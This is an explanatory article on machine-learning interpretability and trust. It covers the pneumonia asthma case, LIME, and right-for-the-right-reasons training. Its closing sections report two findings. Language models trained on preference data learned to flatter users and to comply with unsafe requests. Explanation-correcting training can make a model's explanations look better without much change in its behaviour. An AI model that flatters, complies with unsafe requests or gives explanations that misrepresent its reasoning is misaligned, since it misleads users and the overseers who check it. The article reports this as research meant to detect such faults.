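# Interpretability and trust: when a machine-learning prediction rests on the right reasons

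## Accurate predictions and what it means to trust them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand a model's predictions. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and they want interpretability for several reasons. A common one is trust. People want to check what a prediction is based on before they act on it, because a model can predict accurately using features that have nothing to do with the task. The usual test of accuracy may not reveal this.

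### How researchers fit and test a model

A learned model is a function from inputs to predictions, with parameters that a computer has fitted to data rather than rules that a programmer has written by hand. In supervised learning, the most common approach, each input in the data is paired with a label, such as a CT scan with a note on whether the patient had a tumour, or an email with a mark showing whether it is spam. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. To automate a decision, engineers add a rule that turns the output into an action. A spam filter, for example, discards any message whose predicted probability of being spam exceeds a set threshold.

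A model could do perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers split the data at random, fit the model to one part and test it on the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of the n held-out examples for which the model's prediction f(xᵢ) on input xᵢ equals the label yᵢ. Because the split is random, this score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on further examples from the same source.

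A model's test accuracy does not estimate how well it will do elsewhere. Distribution shift is any difference between the data researchers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Some shifts come from outside the model, as when an online shop adds new products and its customers' tastes change. Others come from people responding to the model. For example, borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them more likely to repay.

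Distribution shift does the most damage to a model that depends on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not in the conditions that matter. The magazine version of computer scientist Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives an example. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs, an image classifier may come to label every orange object a basketball. Its accuracy on held-out photographs will be high because they contain no other orange objects either, but it would mislabel a pumpkin as a basketball.

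### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a group of clinicians and machine-learning researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, using 46 findings from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, breathing rate and blood chemistry. All eight models did well. Among the roughly 30 percent of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 percent died, compared with about 11 percent of patients overall.

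One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that outputs readable statements of the form "if these findings, then this risk". It gave an early sign that an accurate model might not be a useful one. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, found that their most accurate set of rules classified 89.9 percent of the test patients correctly. Calling everyone low risk would have scored 89.6 percent, because that many survived. The rules came close to doing that, putting 98.9 percent of patients in the low-risk group, including 422 of the 451 who died. The clinicians wanted a low-risk group in which no more than about 1 percent died, and a set of rules that met this requirement was right only 44.6 percent of the time, because it sent so many survivors to hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues applied a known remedy,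 which is to penalize the dangerous error more heavily than the harmless one.

The next problem did not show in any score. On one of the project's datasets, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took the rule to the doctors on the project, who thought it over and replied that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early. Hospitals, knowing the danger, admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment works so well that fewer of them die than of pneumonia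 patients in general. (The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact; in Caruana's later telling it is the doctors' best guess.)

The rule was therefore accurate on the records. It was dangerous for triage, the decision about whom to admit. The records supported an estimate of

P(death | asthma, the care that hospitals gave)

while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

P(death | asthma, treatment at home).

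No patient in the 14,199 records had been treated at home, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They stated this assumption openly, called high accuracy a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for a useful decision aid, and proposed a trial in which only some clinicians would have the aid. The assumption fails badly for asthma, because the patients' low risk resulted from hospital treatment that they would not receive if they were sent home. A held-out test could not have revealed this problem. Doctors had treated the asthma patients in the test set in the same way as those in the training set, so a model that rated asthma as dangerous, as it should for triage, would have scored worse.

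Neural networks, which compute a prediction through many layers or units of weighted sums, were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is chance.) The team nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but could not find out what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the network to rate pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single visible weight that anyone could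 change.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. Such a model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the outcome, g is a fixed transformation (here the log odds of death), each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. A reader can plot every curve and see how much a given age or blood pressure adds to the risk. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, a less readable method, at 0.846. It contained the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which nobody on the original project had noticed. The authors suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, and noted that an expert could delete or redraw the suspect curves.

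This is good evidence that a readable model can reveal a fault that accuracy conceals, but the evidence is limited. Nobody inspected the neural networks, so the claim that they had learned the asthma pattern is a plausible inference from simpler models having learned it from such data. The rule learner was readable too but never produced the chest-pain rule, so reading one model is an uncertain way to learn about another. Recognizing that the asthma rule was a mistake also required doctors who knew what asthma does and how hospitals respond to it, as well as a readable model.

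It also required deciding what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting the cost of care should keep the asthma pattern, because its patients will continue to receive intensive treatment and the pattern makes the forecast more accurate. Using the same pattern to decide who needs that treatment could kill patients. In a later interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data has picked up half a dozen patterns that are true in the data and wrong for the intended use. That is a sweeping claim from a leading advocate of readable models, but the underlying problem is general, because hospitals rarely leave patients they believe to be in danger untreated, and so their records seldom show what would have happened without treatment.

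Monitoring a model's accuracy after its release does not always reveal such faults. In the pneumonia case it probably would have, but only after some deaths, because asthma patients sent home would have died more often than predicted and the score would have dropped. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can cause harm without its score falling. Its example is a hospital that rations palliative radiotherapy by predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumours respond best to radiation. Those patients now die sooner, as predicted, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups and raises the model's AUC. In the paper's simplified setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that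 previously treated everyone or no one, AUC can rise after release whether the new policy harms or benefits patients. The effect on patients depends on whom the hospital treated before and on whether the policy treats those with the better or the worse outlook.

### Lipton's map and his challenge

Cases like these explain why people ask for interpretability, but what they are asking for varies. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sorted the literature by its aims and its methods, and found that papers often declared a model interpretable without saying in what sense. What the aims have in common, Lipton argued, is a mismatch between what a held-out test measures and what people care about when they use the model. There are five of them:

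- **Trust:** grounds for relying on the model, in a sense that authors seldom spell out.
- **Causality:** hypotheses about causes that scientists can go on to test, such as an association between a drug and birth defects.
- **Transferability:** assurance that the model will keep working when conditions change (the asthma rule is Lipton's example of one that would not).
- **Informativeness:** help for a human decision-maker beyond the bare output, as when a diagnostic model points to similar past cases.
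- **Fairness:** a way to check that decisions meet ethical standards, for instance that predictions of reoffending do not discriminate by race.

Researchers propose four properties to meet these aims. The first three are kinds of transparency, meaning that a person can understand how the model works, and the fourth leaves the model unchanged.

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the parameters and work out the prediction in reasonable time.
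- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will settle on a single solution.
- **Post hoc explanation:** a separate method gives an account of a prediction afterwards, in the form of a sentence, a heat map over an image, a set of similar examples, or the small linear model that a method called LIME fits around one prediction.

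A model can have some of these properties and lack others. Lipton disputed many researchers' assumption that linear models, which add up weighted features, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He argued that a linear model with thousands of features is harder to simulate than a compact network. Its weights can also mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. A developer who tunes post hoc explanations to satisfy users may end up with explanations that are plausible but false. Lipton noted that people give such explanations too, as when an admissions office cites "leadership" for a decision that was in fact based on race.

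Lipton examined trust as a reason for wanting interpretable models. If trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. People who want interpretability for the sake of trust must therefore mean something more, and Lipton considered three possibilities. Trust might be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, though that feeling may serve no purpose. It might be confidence that the model will do well by the real objective when the training objective differs from it. For example, a police force could trust a model to forecast recorded crime but not to allow for bias in the records. Trust might also be willingness to hand over control, which depends on where the model errs. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they also err, but a model that fails on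 cases they find easy needs a supervisor.

The challenge is partly right, but it depends on what "perform well" means. The pneumonia models performed well on held-out records and were still unsafe. Accuracy in use would be enough to justify trust, but nobody has measured it yet when people must decide whether to trust a model.

### Trust in a stated contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) starts from a definition in sociology, where trusting people means expecting them to serve one's interests and accepting being vulnerable to what they do. Someone is vulnerable in this sense if something bad could happen and they know it. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model is vulnerable because a wrong score may lead to a default. Trust requires something to be at stake, so a survey that asks people whether they "trust" a model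 on a trivial task does not measure trust.

Jacovi and colleagues use the term "contract" for what a person trusts a model to do, and they insist that the contract be explicit. It might be, for example, that the model will predict correctly, that it will not discriminate by race, or that it will protect private data. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill it. Trustworthiness is a property of the model and trust is an attitude of the person, so someone can trust a model that is not trustworthy or fail to trust one that is.

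On Jacovi and colleagues' account, trusting a model to meet the contract of being correct means being able to tell its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. A single accuracy score isn't enough for this. They describe a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. Suppose such a model assesses 1,000 loan applicants, half salaried and half self-employed, and is right about 450 of the salaried applicants and 50 of the self-employed. Its accuracy is only 50 percent, but a loan officer who learns the pattern can rely on it for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest. The explanation makes the model useful without changing the model or its accuracy.

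That gives one answer to Lipton, since overall accuracy does not provide this knowledge, but interpretation is not the only way to get it. The loan officer could learn the same thing by breaking the test results down by employment. Jacovi and colleagues note that well-calibrated probabilities, which show how likely each prediction is to be right, can have the same effect. An explanation may still help the officer decide which breakdown to try.

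Trust can also have the wrong cause. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Experimenters can in principle test for this. Someone who trusts a diagnostic tool for its polished screens would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent. Distrust is likewise warranted when the model's inability to fulfill the contract causes it.

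Warranted trust has two sources. The first is the model's reasoning, which can give a person intrinsic trust. The person must understand how the model actually reaches its predictions, and that process must match what they already expect of good reasoning, as when a doctor supports a diagnosis with respected studies. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, but gains no intrinsic trust from it if they have no idea how an expert would decide. The expectations can be modest, for example that the number of commas in a text should not affect the model's prediction about it.

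Extrinsic trust is based on observed behaviour, such as a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. For a model, the evidence may be test results, performance in use or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. Trusting a model on this basis means trusting the evaluation. A test deserves that trust only if its data represent future cases, those cases do not change much over time, and a good score implies that the model can fulfil the contract.

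In the pneumonia project, the contract was that a model would call patients low risk only if they would be safe at home. The test measured deaths in hospital, so a good score did not imply that a model could meet the contract, and by these definitions trust based on the score would have been unwarranted. The doctors' distrust was warranted, and it was intrinsic because it came from seeing the asthma rule, which contradicted what they knew.

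Some philosophers object to the word "trust". *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if trust between people requires the right motives as well as reliability, an AI system is not an appropriate object of trust, because it has no goodwill towards anyone. The review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that others adapt theories of trust to cover AI or treat trust in AI as a separate kind. Jacovi and colleagues use the word only for systems to which users attribute intentions, and say that "reliance" can be used for others. The choice of word matters little here, because a doctor who merely relies on a model when deciding whether to admit a patient still needs good grounds for doing so.

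The main disagreement is over what counts as good grounds for trusting a prediction. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers explanation, simpler design and proven reliability as remedies for opaque medical models, and the wider literature has others. The right-reasons view is that interpretability exists to let people check whether a prediction rests on considerations that bear on the question, and to trust it on that basis. Five other views compete with it. One is that models should be simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Another is that interpreting a neural network means giving a true account of the computation inside it, however complicated. A third is that a model is interpretable only relative to an audience and its purpose. Reliabilists hold that thorough testing can earn trust without any interpretation. Finally, some philosophers want a justification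 of the decision, which people can give and dispute without explaining the model.

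## Trust that predictions rest on the right reasons

Many different rules can fit the same data. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish between rules that disagree only on cases missing from that data, so choosing between them requires other information. On the right-reasons view, experts often already have this information.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave this view a definition. An accurate model is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge". Anyone who trusts a model on these grounds accepts three claims:

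1. The model has a decision rule, meaning that its predictions depend on the input in a regular way that a person could state.
2. People can learn what the rule is.
3. The rule is a good one.

Any of these can be false. A large network may treat so many kinds of input differently that the shortest statement of its rule is the network itself. A rule may exist, but people may be mistaken about it because they have a misleading explanation. People may also know the rule and see that it is bad, as the doctors on the pneumonia project did with the asthma rule. Researchers dispute what makes a rule good, since a rule can generalize well without matching anything that experts know. Someone who has established all three has what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust.

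Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave practical arguments for checking the reasons behind a model's predictions. Developers often overestimate how well a model will do in use. One cause is data leakage, where the training and test data contain a signal that will be missing once the model is in use. In a case that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, a patient's identification number turned out to be a strong predictor of the label. A developer would struggle to notice this from the records and predictions, but would see it at once if an explanation listed the number among the reasons. The developer would also know to delete that feature. Knowing the reasons also helps with goals that are hard to measure. For example, a developer who expects clickbait to drive readers away in the long run might choose a slightly less accurate recommendation model because it gives little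 weight to signs of clickbait.

People can judge the reasons for a prediction without understanding the whole model. A single prediction that rests on a bad reason can be enough to withhold trust in the model. Granting trust takes more than one good reason, because the model's other predictions may rest on different reasons.

### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method for finding out a model's reasons, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. The method has five steps:

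1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognize. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random. Each copy z has a short description z′, a list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain.
3. Run the model f on every copy and record its output f(z), such as the probability it gives to a class.
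4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model g to the weighted outputs, allowing it to use no more than K parts.

The weights of g are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ]

where the sum runs over the altered copies. The first term measures how badly g imitates the model near x. The second, Ω(g), measures how complicated g is. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments it is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, so it works as a strict limit on length. Solving this exactly would take too long, so the program first selects K parts with a standard method for choosing features and then fits their weights by least squares.

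Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism if it contains the word "Posting" and 0.3 if it does not, regardless of its other words. Copies of the post that keep "Posting" will score 0.9, and the others will score 0.3. The linear model that best fits these scores starts at 0.3, adds 0.6 if "Posting" is present, and gives every other word zero weight. A reader can see from this that the classifier does not use the content of the post.

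LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. However, its explanations can include only the parts chosen in the first step. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, a list of image patches will not reveal this. A linear model may also fit badly when f bends sharply even close to x, although the size of the remaining error gives some indication of this.

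To test whether LIME's explanations were accurate, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable model on product reviews and limited them to ten features per prediction, so they knew which features each model had used. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features on average. This supports the claim that people can learn a model's rule, but only for models whose rule they could already read. Researchers have since found serious failures in feature attribution methods, including LIME, on models whose rules nobody can read directly.

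An explanation of one prediction isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that selects a small set of examples for a person to inspect. It scores each feature by how much it matters across all the explanations, then repeatedly adds the example whose explanation covers the most important features not yet shown. This keeps people from reading many explanations that mention the same word.

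### What people did with the explanations

The best-known test used posts from two internet newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on these posts, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Even without headers, the classifier learned the names of people who posted often.

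Ribeiro and colleagues then trained a second classifier after removing many of these features from the training data by hand. To estimate how well the two classifiers would do in the real world, they collected 819 web pages about each subject.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

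A developer who went by held-out accuracy would pick the worse model, which does little better than chance on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between the two. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each version of the study had 100 workers, and each worker saw six documents with up to six highlighted words from each classifier. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all versions, and best when LIME produced the explanations and the selection procedure chose the documents.

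This is evidence for the right-reasons view, because people with no access to the web pages chose better than someone going by the accuracy score would have. But every worker saw explanations of some kind, so the study does not show how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone. The fault was also unusually easy to recognize, since anyone can tell that the word "Host" has no bearing on whether a text is about Christianity.

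In a follow-up, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained a classifier for each person. Five new people then worked on each of these classifiers, and five more on each result, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each classifier took about eleven minutes of people's time. The workers deleted about 200 words on average, and 174 words were deleted by at least half of them.

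Another experiment, by Ribeiro and colleagues, is often cited as proof that explanations help people judge models. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

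The explanations evidently helped students see what the classifier was doing. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because the students never saw a good classifier. Trust would also have fallen if explanations made people suspicious of every model. To show that explanations help people tell good models from bad ones, an experiment would need to include both and find that people still trusted the good one after seeing its explanations.

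### Training a model to use the right reasons

LIME can reveal a bad rule but does not change it. Deleting a feature and retraining works for words in a list, but is harder when the shortcut is a region of an image that sometimes contains useful information. Ross and colleagues proposed penalizing the model during training for relying on features that an expert has marked as irrelevant.

Ross and colleagues measure a model's reliance on an input feature with the input gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature changes slightly. A large gradient for a pixel means that brightening the pixel a little would alter the prediction. Gradients are much faster to compute than LIME explanations, which matters when a program has to recompute them at every step of training. For images of handwritten digits, they measured about 1.5 seconds per explanation for LIME and less than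 a ten-thousandth of a second for the gradient.

An expert supplies a table A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class, and the θᵢ are the model's parameters. Ross and colleagues call the first term "right answers". It is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the correct class. The second, the "right reasons" term, squares the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each feature the expert has marked and adds up the results. The third is a standard penalty on large parameters. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

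The loss penalizes large gradients for features that experts have marked as irrelevant, but it does not reward large gradients for relevant ones. Ross and colleagues designed it this way because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, and it may properly be small when the prediction is confident. They penalized gradients instead of deleting the marked features because experts' markings can be imprecise.

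Developers usually choose constants such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. If those data also contain the shortcut, this procedure will favour a penalty too weak to remove it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one outweighed the first term so heavily that the model's predictions were no better than chance.

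Ross and colleagues' main demonstration used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary small network got 96 percent of the test digits right. They then created Decoy MNIST by adding a small grey square to a random corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square encoded the digit (255 − 25y for digit y), while in the test images it was random. The same network now scored 99.6 percent on the training images and 55 percent on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

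A second test combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that either set of features could predict the label. The network's average accuracy on test data fell from 92 percent to 81 percent when the researchers removed the four flower features. With a penalty on those features, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them. In both tests the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where it was, which is the best possible situation for this method.

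### A worked example

A model with two features can show what the penalty does. Suppose x₁ is the real signal and x₂ is a shortcut, and in the training data both are +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The model computes a logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logit is +4 or −4 with either weights (2, 2) or weights (4, 0). Both models therefore give the correct class a probability of 98.2 percent on every example, and they have the same cross-entropy loss and the same accuracy on any held-out data from the same source. The standard penalty on large parameters is lower for the model that uses the shortcut, because 2² + 2² = 8 is less than 4² + 0² = 16. Ordinary training from zero weights would also increase both weights equally, because the two features are identical in the data.

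Now suppose x₂ becomes random when the models are in use. The (4, 0) model is still right every time. The (2, 2) model is right when the features agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, its logit is 0, which is a tie. If ties count as half right, its accuracy falls to 75 percent.

The right-reasons penalty distinguishes the two models without any data from the new conditions. With two classes, the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to x₂ is w₂(1 − 2p). For the (2, 2) model, the penalty is about (2 × 0.964)² ≈ 3.7 per example before multiplying by λ₁. For the (4, 0) model, it is zero. The same calculation shows why Ross and colleagues got the best results with log probabilities. When a model is confident, the gradient of the probability itself is close to zero, and squaring it would give a penalty of only about 0.001.

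Unlike a linear model, however, a neural network can use the shortcut without incurring the penalty. Let h(x₂) = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2 and let the logit be 2x₁ + 2h(x₂). Since h(1) = 1 and h(−1) = −1, this model makes exactly the same predictions as the (2, 2) model, and its accuracy also falls to 75 percent when x₂ is random. But the slope of h is zero at both 1 and −1, so the penalty is zero. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in x₂, while the shortcut depends on the jump between −1 and 1. Training need not find such a function, and on Decoy MNIST it evidently did not, since accuracy recovered. Still, a low penalty does not prove that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

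A penalty of this kind also could not have fully corrected the pneumonia model. If doctors had marked asthma as irrelevant, training would have pushed the model to ignore it. But asthma is a reason to admit a patient, so a model that ignores it would still underestimate the risk to people with asthma. Ross and colleagues suggested, as future work, letting experts specify whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction.

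### Several accurate models from the same data

Experts may not know in advance which features are misleading. For such cases, Ross and colleagues devised a procedure called "find-another-explanation". The program first trains a model with no features marked as irrelevant. It then computes the input gradients for all the training examples and marks the features with large gradients, usually at least two-thirds of the largest value. Next, it trains a second model with a penalty on those features, which pushes it towards a different rule. It adds the features with large gradients in the second model to the list and trains a third. The process repeats until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then compares the models and picks the one with the best reasons.

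Ross and colleagues first tried this procedure on tiny coloured images that could be classified equally well by two rules. One rule checked whether the four corners had the same colour, and the other checked whether three pixels at the top all had different colours. Ordinary training led to the corner rule every time. With the procedure, the first model used the corner rule, the second used the other rule, and the third, with neither rule left to use, did no better than chance. On the data that mixed flowers and tumours, the first model relied heavily on the flower features, while later models had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later models used the grey squares again. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable.

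These results support the right-reasons view's premise that accuracy alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns. The procedure also saves the expert work, because they compare a few finished models instead of annotating thousands of inputs. It works best when each model relies mainly on one rule. In the worked example, starting from the (4, 0) model, the procedure would mark x₁ and lead to a model that uses only x₂. Starting from the (2, 2) model, it would mark both features because their gradients are equal, and the real signal would be lost along with the shortcut.

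### Explanation-guided training of image and text models

Researchers now use the term "explanation-guided learning" for methods that train a model on people's reasons as well as their labels. They disagree about how well it works to penalize a model for relying on the wrong reasons.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that discouraging a model from using wrong reasons does not necessarily lead it to use the right ones, because it can be wrong in many ways. They also point out that the two parts of the loss can push the parameters in opposite directions and cancel out. Their method instead alternates between two stages. The first trains the network on labels as usual. The second uses a copy of each image with everything hidden except the part that justifies the label, such as the pointed top of a fox's head, and adjusts one layer so that the full image produces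 internal features similar to those of the masked copy.

Tao and Shokri checked whether networks had learned the intended rule by testing them on new shapes that followed the same rule. They trained networks on 100 images to tell whether a triangle points up or down, then tested them on pentagons. Average accuracy over 30 networks was 67.3 percent with ordinary training, 60.5 percent with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 85.5 percent with the two-stage method. The two-stage method's advantage shrank with more data and disappeared in one test with 1,000 unevenly divided images. Most of these experiments concern learning from few examples, which is a different problem from avoiding a known shortcut.

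Penalties did better in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), which does not need experts to mark up images by hand. A language model lists the visible parts that identify each kind of object, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a second model locates those parts in each photograph. Further training then raises the image classifier's attribution scores inside these regions and lowers them outside, while keeping its predictions stable. Training on only 1,500 photographs from 500 categories raised accuracy by an average of about 7 percentage points on photographs that standard models tend to get wrong, and by about 6 on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The gains were as large for another 500 categories left out of this training, so the classifiers had not just memorized where to look for particular objects.

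Elisha and colleagues also removed parts of their loss to see which mattered. On the photographs that standard models get wrong, the full method raised one classifier's accuracy from 16.1 to 24.1 percent. Accuracy stayed at 24.1 percent without the term that raises scores inside the marked regions, but fell to 19.1 percent without the term that lowers scores outside them. On these images, almost all the benefit that depended on the masks came from discouraging wrong reasons, the approach Ross and colleagues had proposed.

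The evidence from text is mixed. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on tasks such as detecting hate speech and recognizing arguments. They penalized attention to words that human annotators had not highlighted as the reason for the label. This sometimes helped a model handle new topics, but the results varied by task and model. The passages most informative about the label were not the ones that helped most in training.

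All these methods assume, as Ross and colleagues stated openly, that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, correcting the explanations should correct the behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this directly. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the item, or a tint over the whole image. In the hardest setting, the shortcut matched the correct label in 95 percent of the training images. Because they built the images themselves, they could show a network the clothing alone or the shortcut alone and measure which it relied on.

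They compared two ways of using the same information about where the clothing was. One penalized or corrected the network's attribution scores, following Ross and colleagues. The other left those scores alone and added training images with everything but the clothing blanked out.

| Method | Largest average gain in share of attribution on the clothing | Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut |
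|---|---|---|
| Correcting the attribution scores | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| Training on the clothing alone | smaller | 4.8 points |

Correcting the scores therefore made the explanations look much better but changed the networks' behaviour only a little. Even the accuracy gains may be overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images without the shortcut, and a developer who had such images would hardly need an explanation to find the problem. Training on the clothing alone worked well against the corner square and the matching backgrounds, but less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is removed.

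The experiment used small artificial images, and the authors do not conclude that correcting explanations is useless. But it does show that training on a model's explanations can make them less reliable as evidence of the rule it uses. After such training, a good explanation may only mean that the model learned to produce good explanations, so people need a separate test of its behaviour, such as showing it the shortcut on its own.

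### The same aim in language models

An expert can seldom mark a region of a language model's input as irrelevant. Developers adjust these models after initial training, often by showing them pairs of answers and rewarding the preferred one. The preferred answers may differ from the others in ways nobody intended, such as flattering the user or using more bold type, and the model learns these differences too.

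In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for such differences before training begins. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They group related features and compare how strongly each group is active in preferred and rejected answers. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a public dataset, these differences across the dataset accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about specific kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58 percent. Using this method, they found that many examples in the dataset rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored worse on a safety test.

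A developer who finds an unwanted concept can stop the model from learning it. One way is to subtract a score for the concept from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept. This resembles the right-reasons penalty, but it applies to a concept in the model's answer instead of a feature of its input. Another way is to remove the relevant training text. To keep the concept from becoming a general habit, the developer can also ask for it in the prompt during training, or push the model's internal activity towards it during training. In tests where Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5 percent of the data, most of these methods greatly reduced the trait. Removing individual words worked less well for traits that spread across a whole answer.

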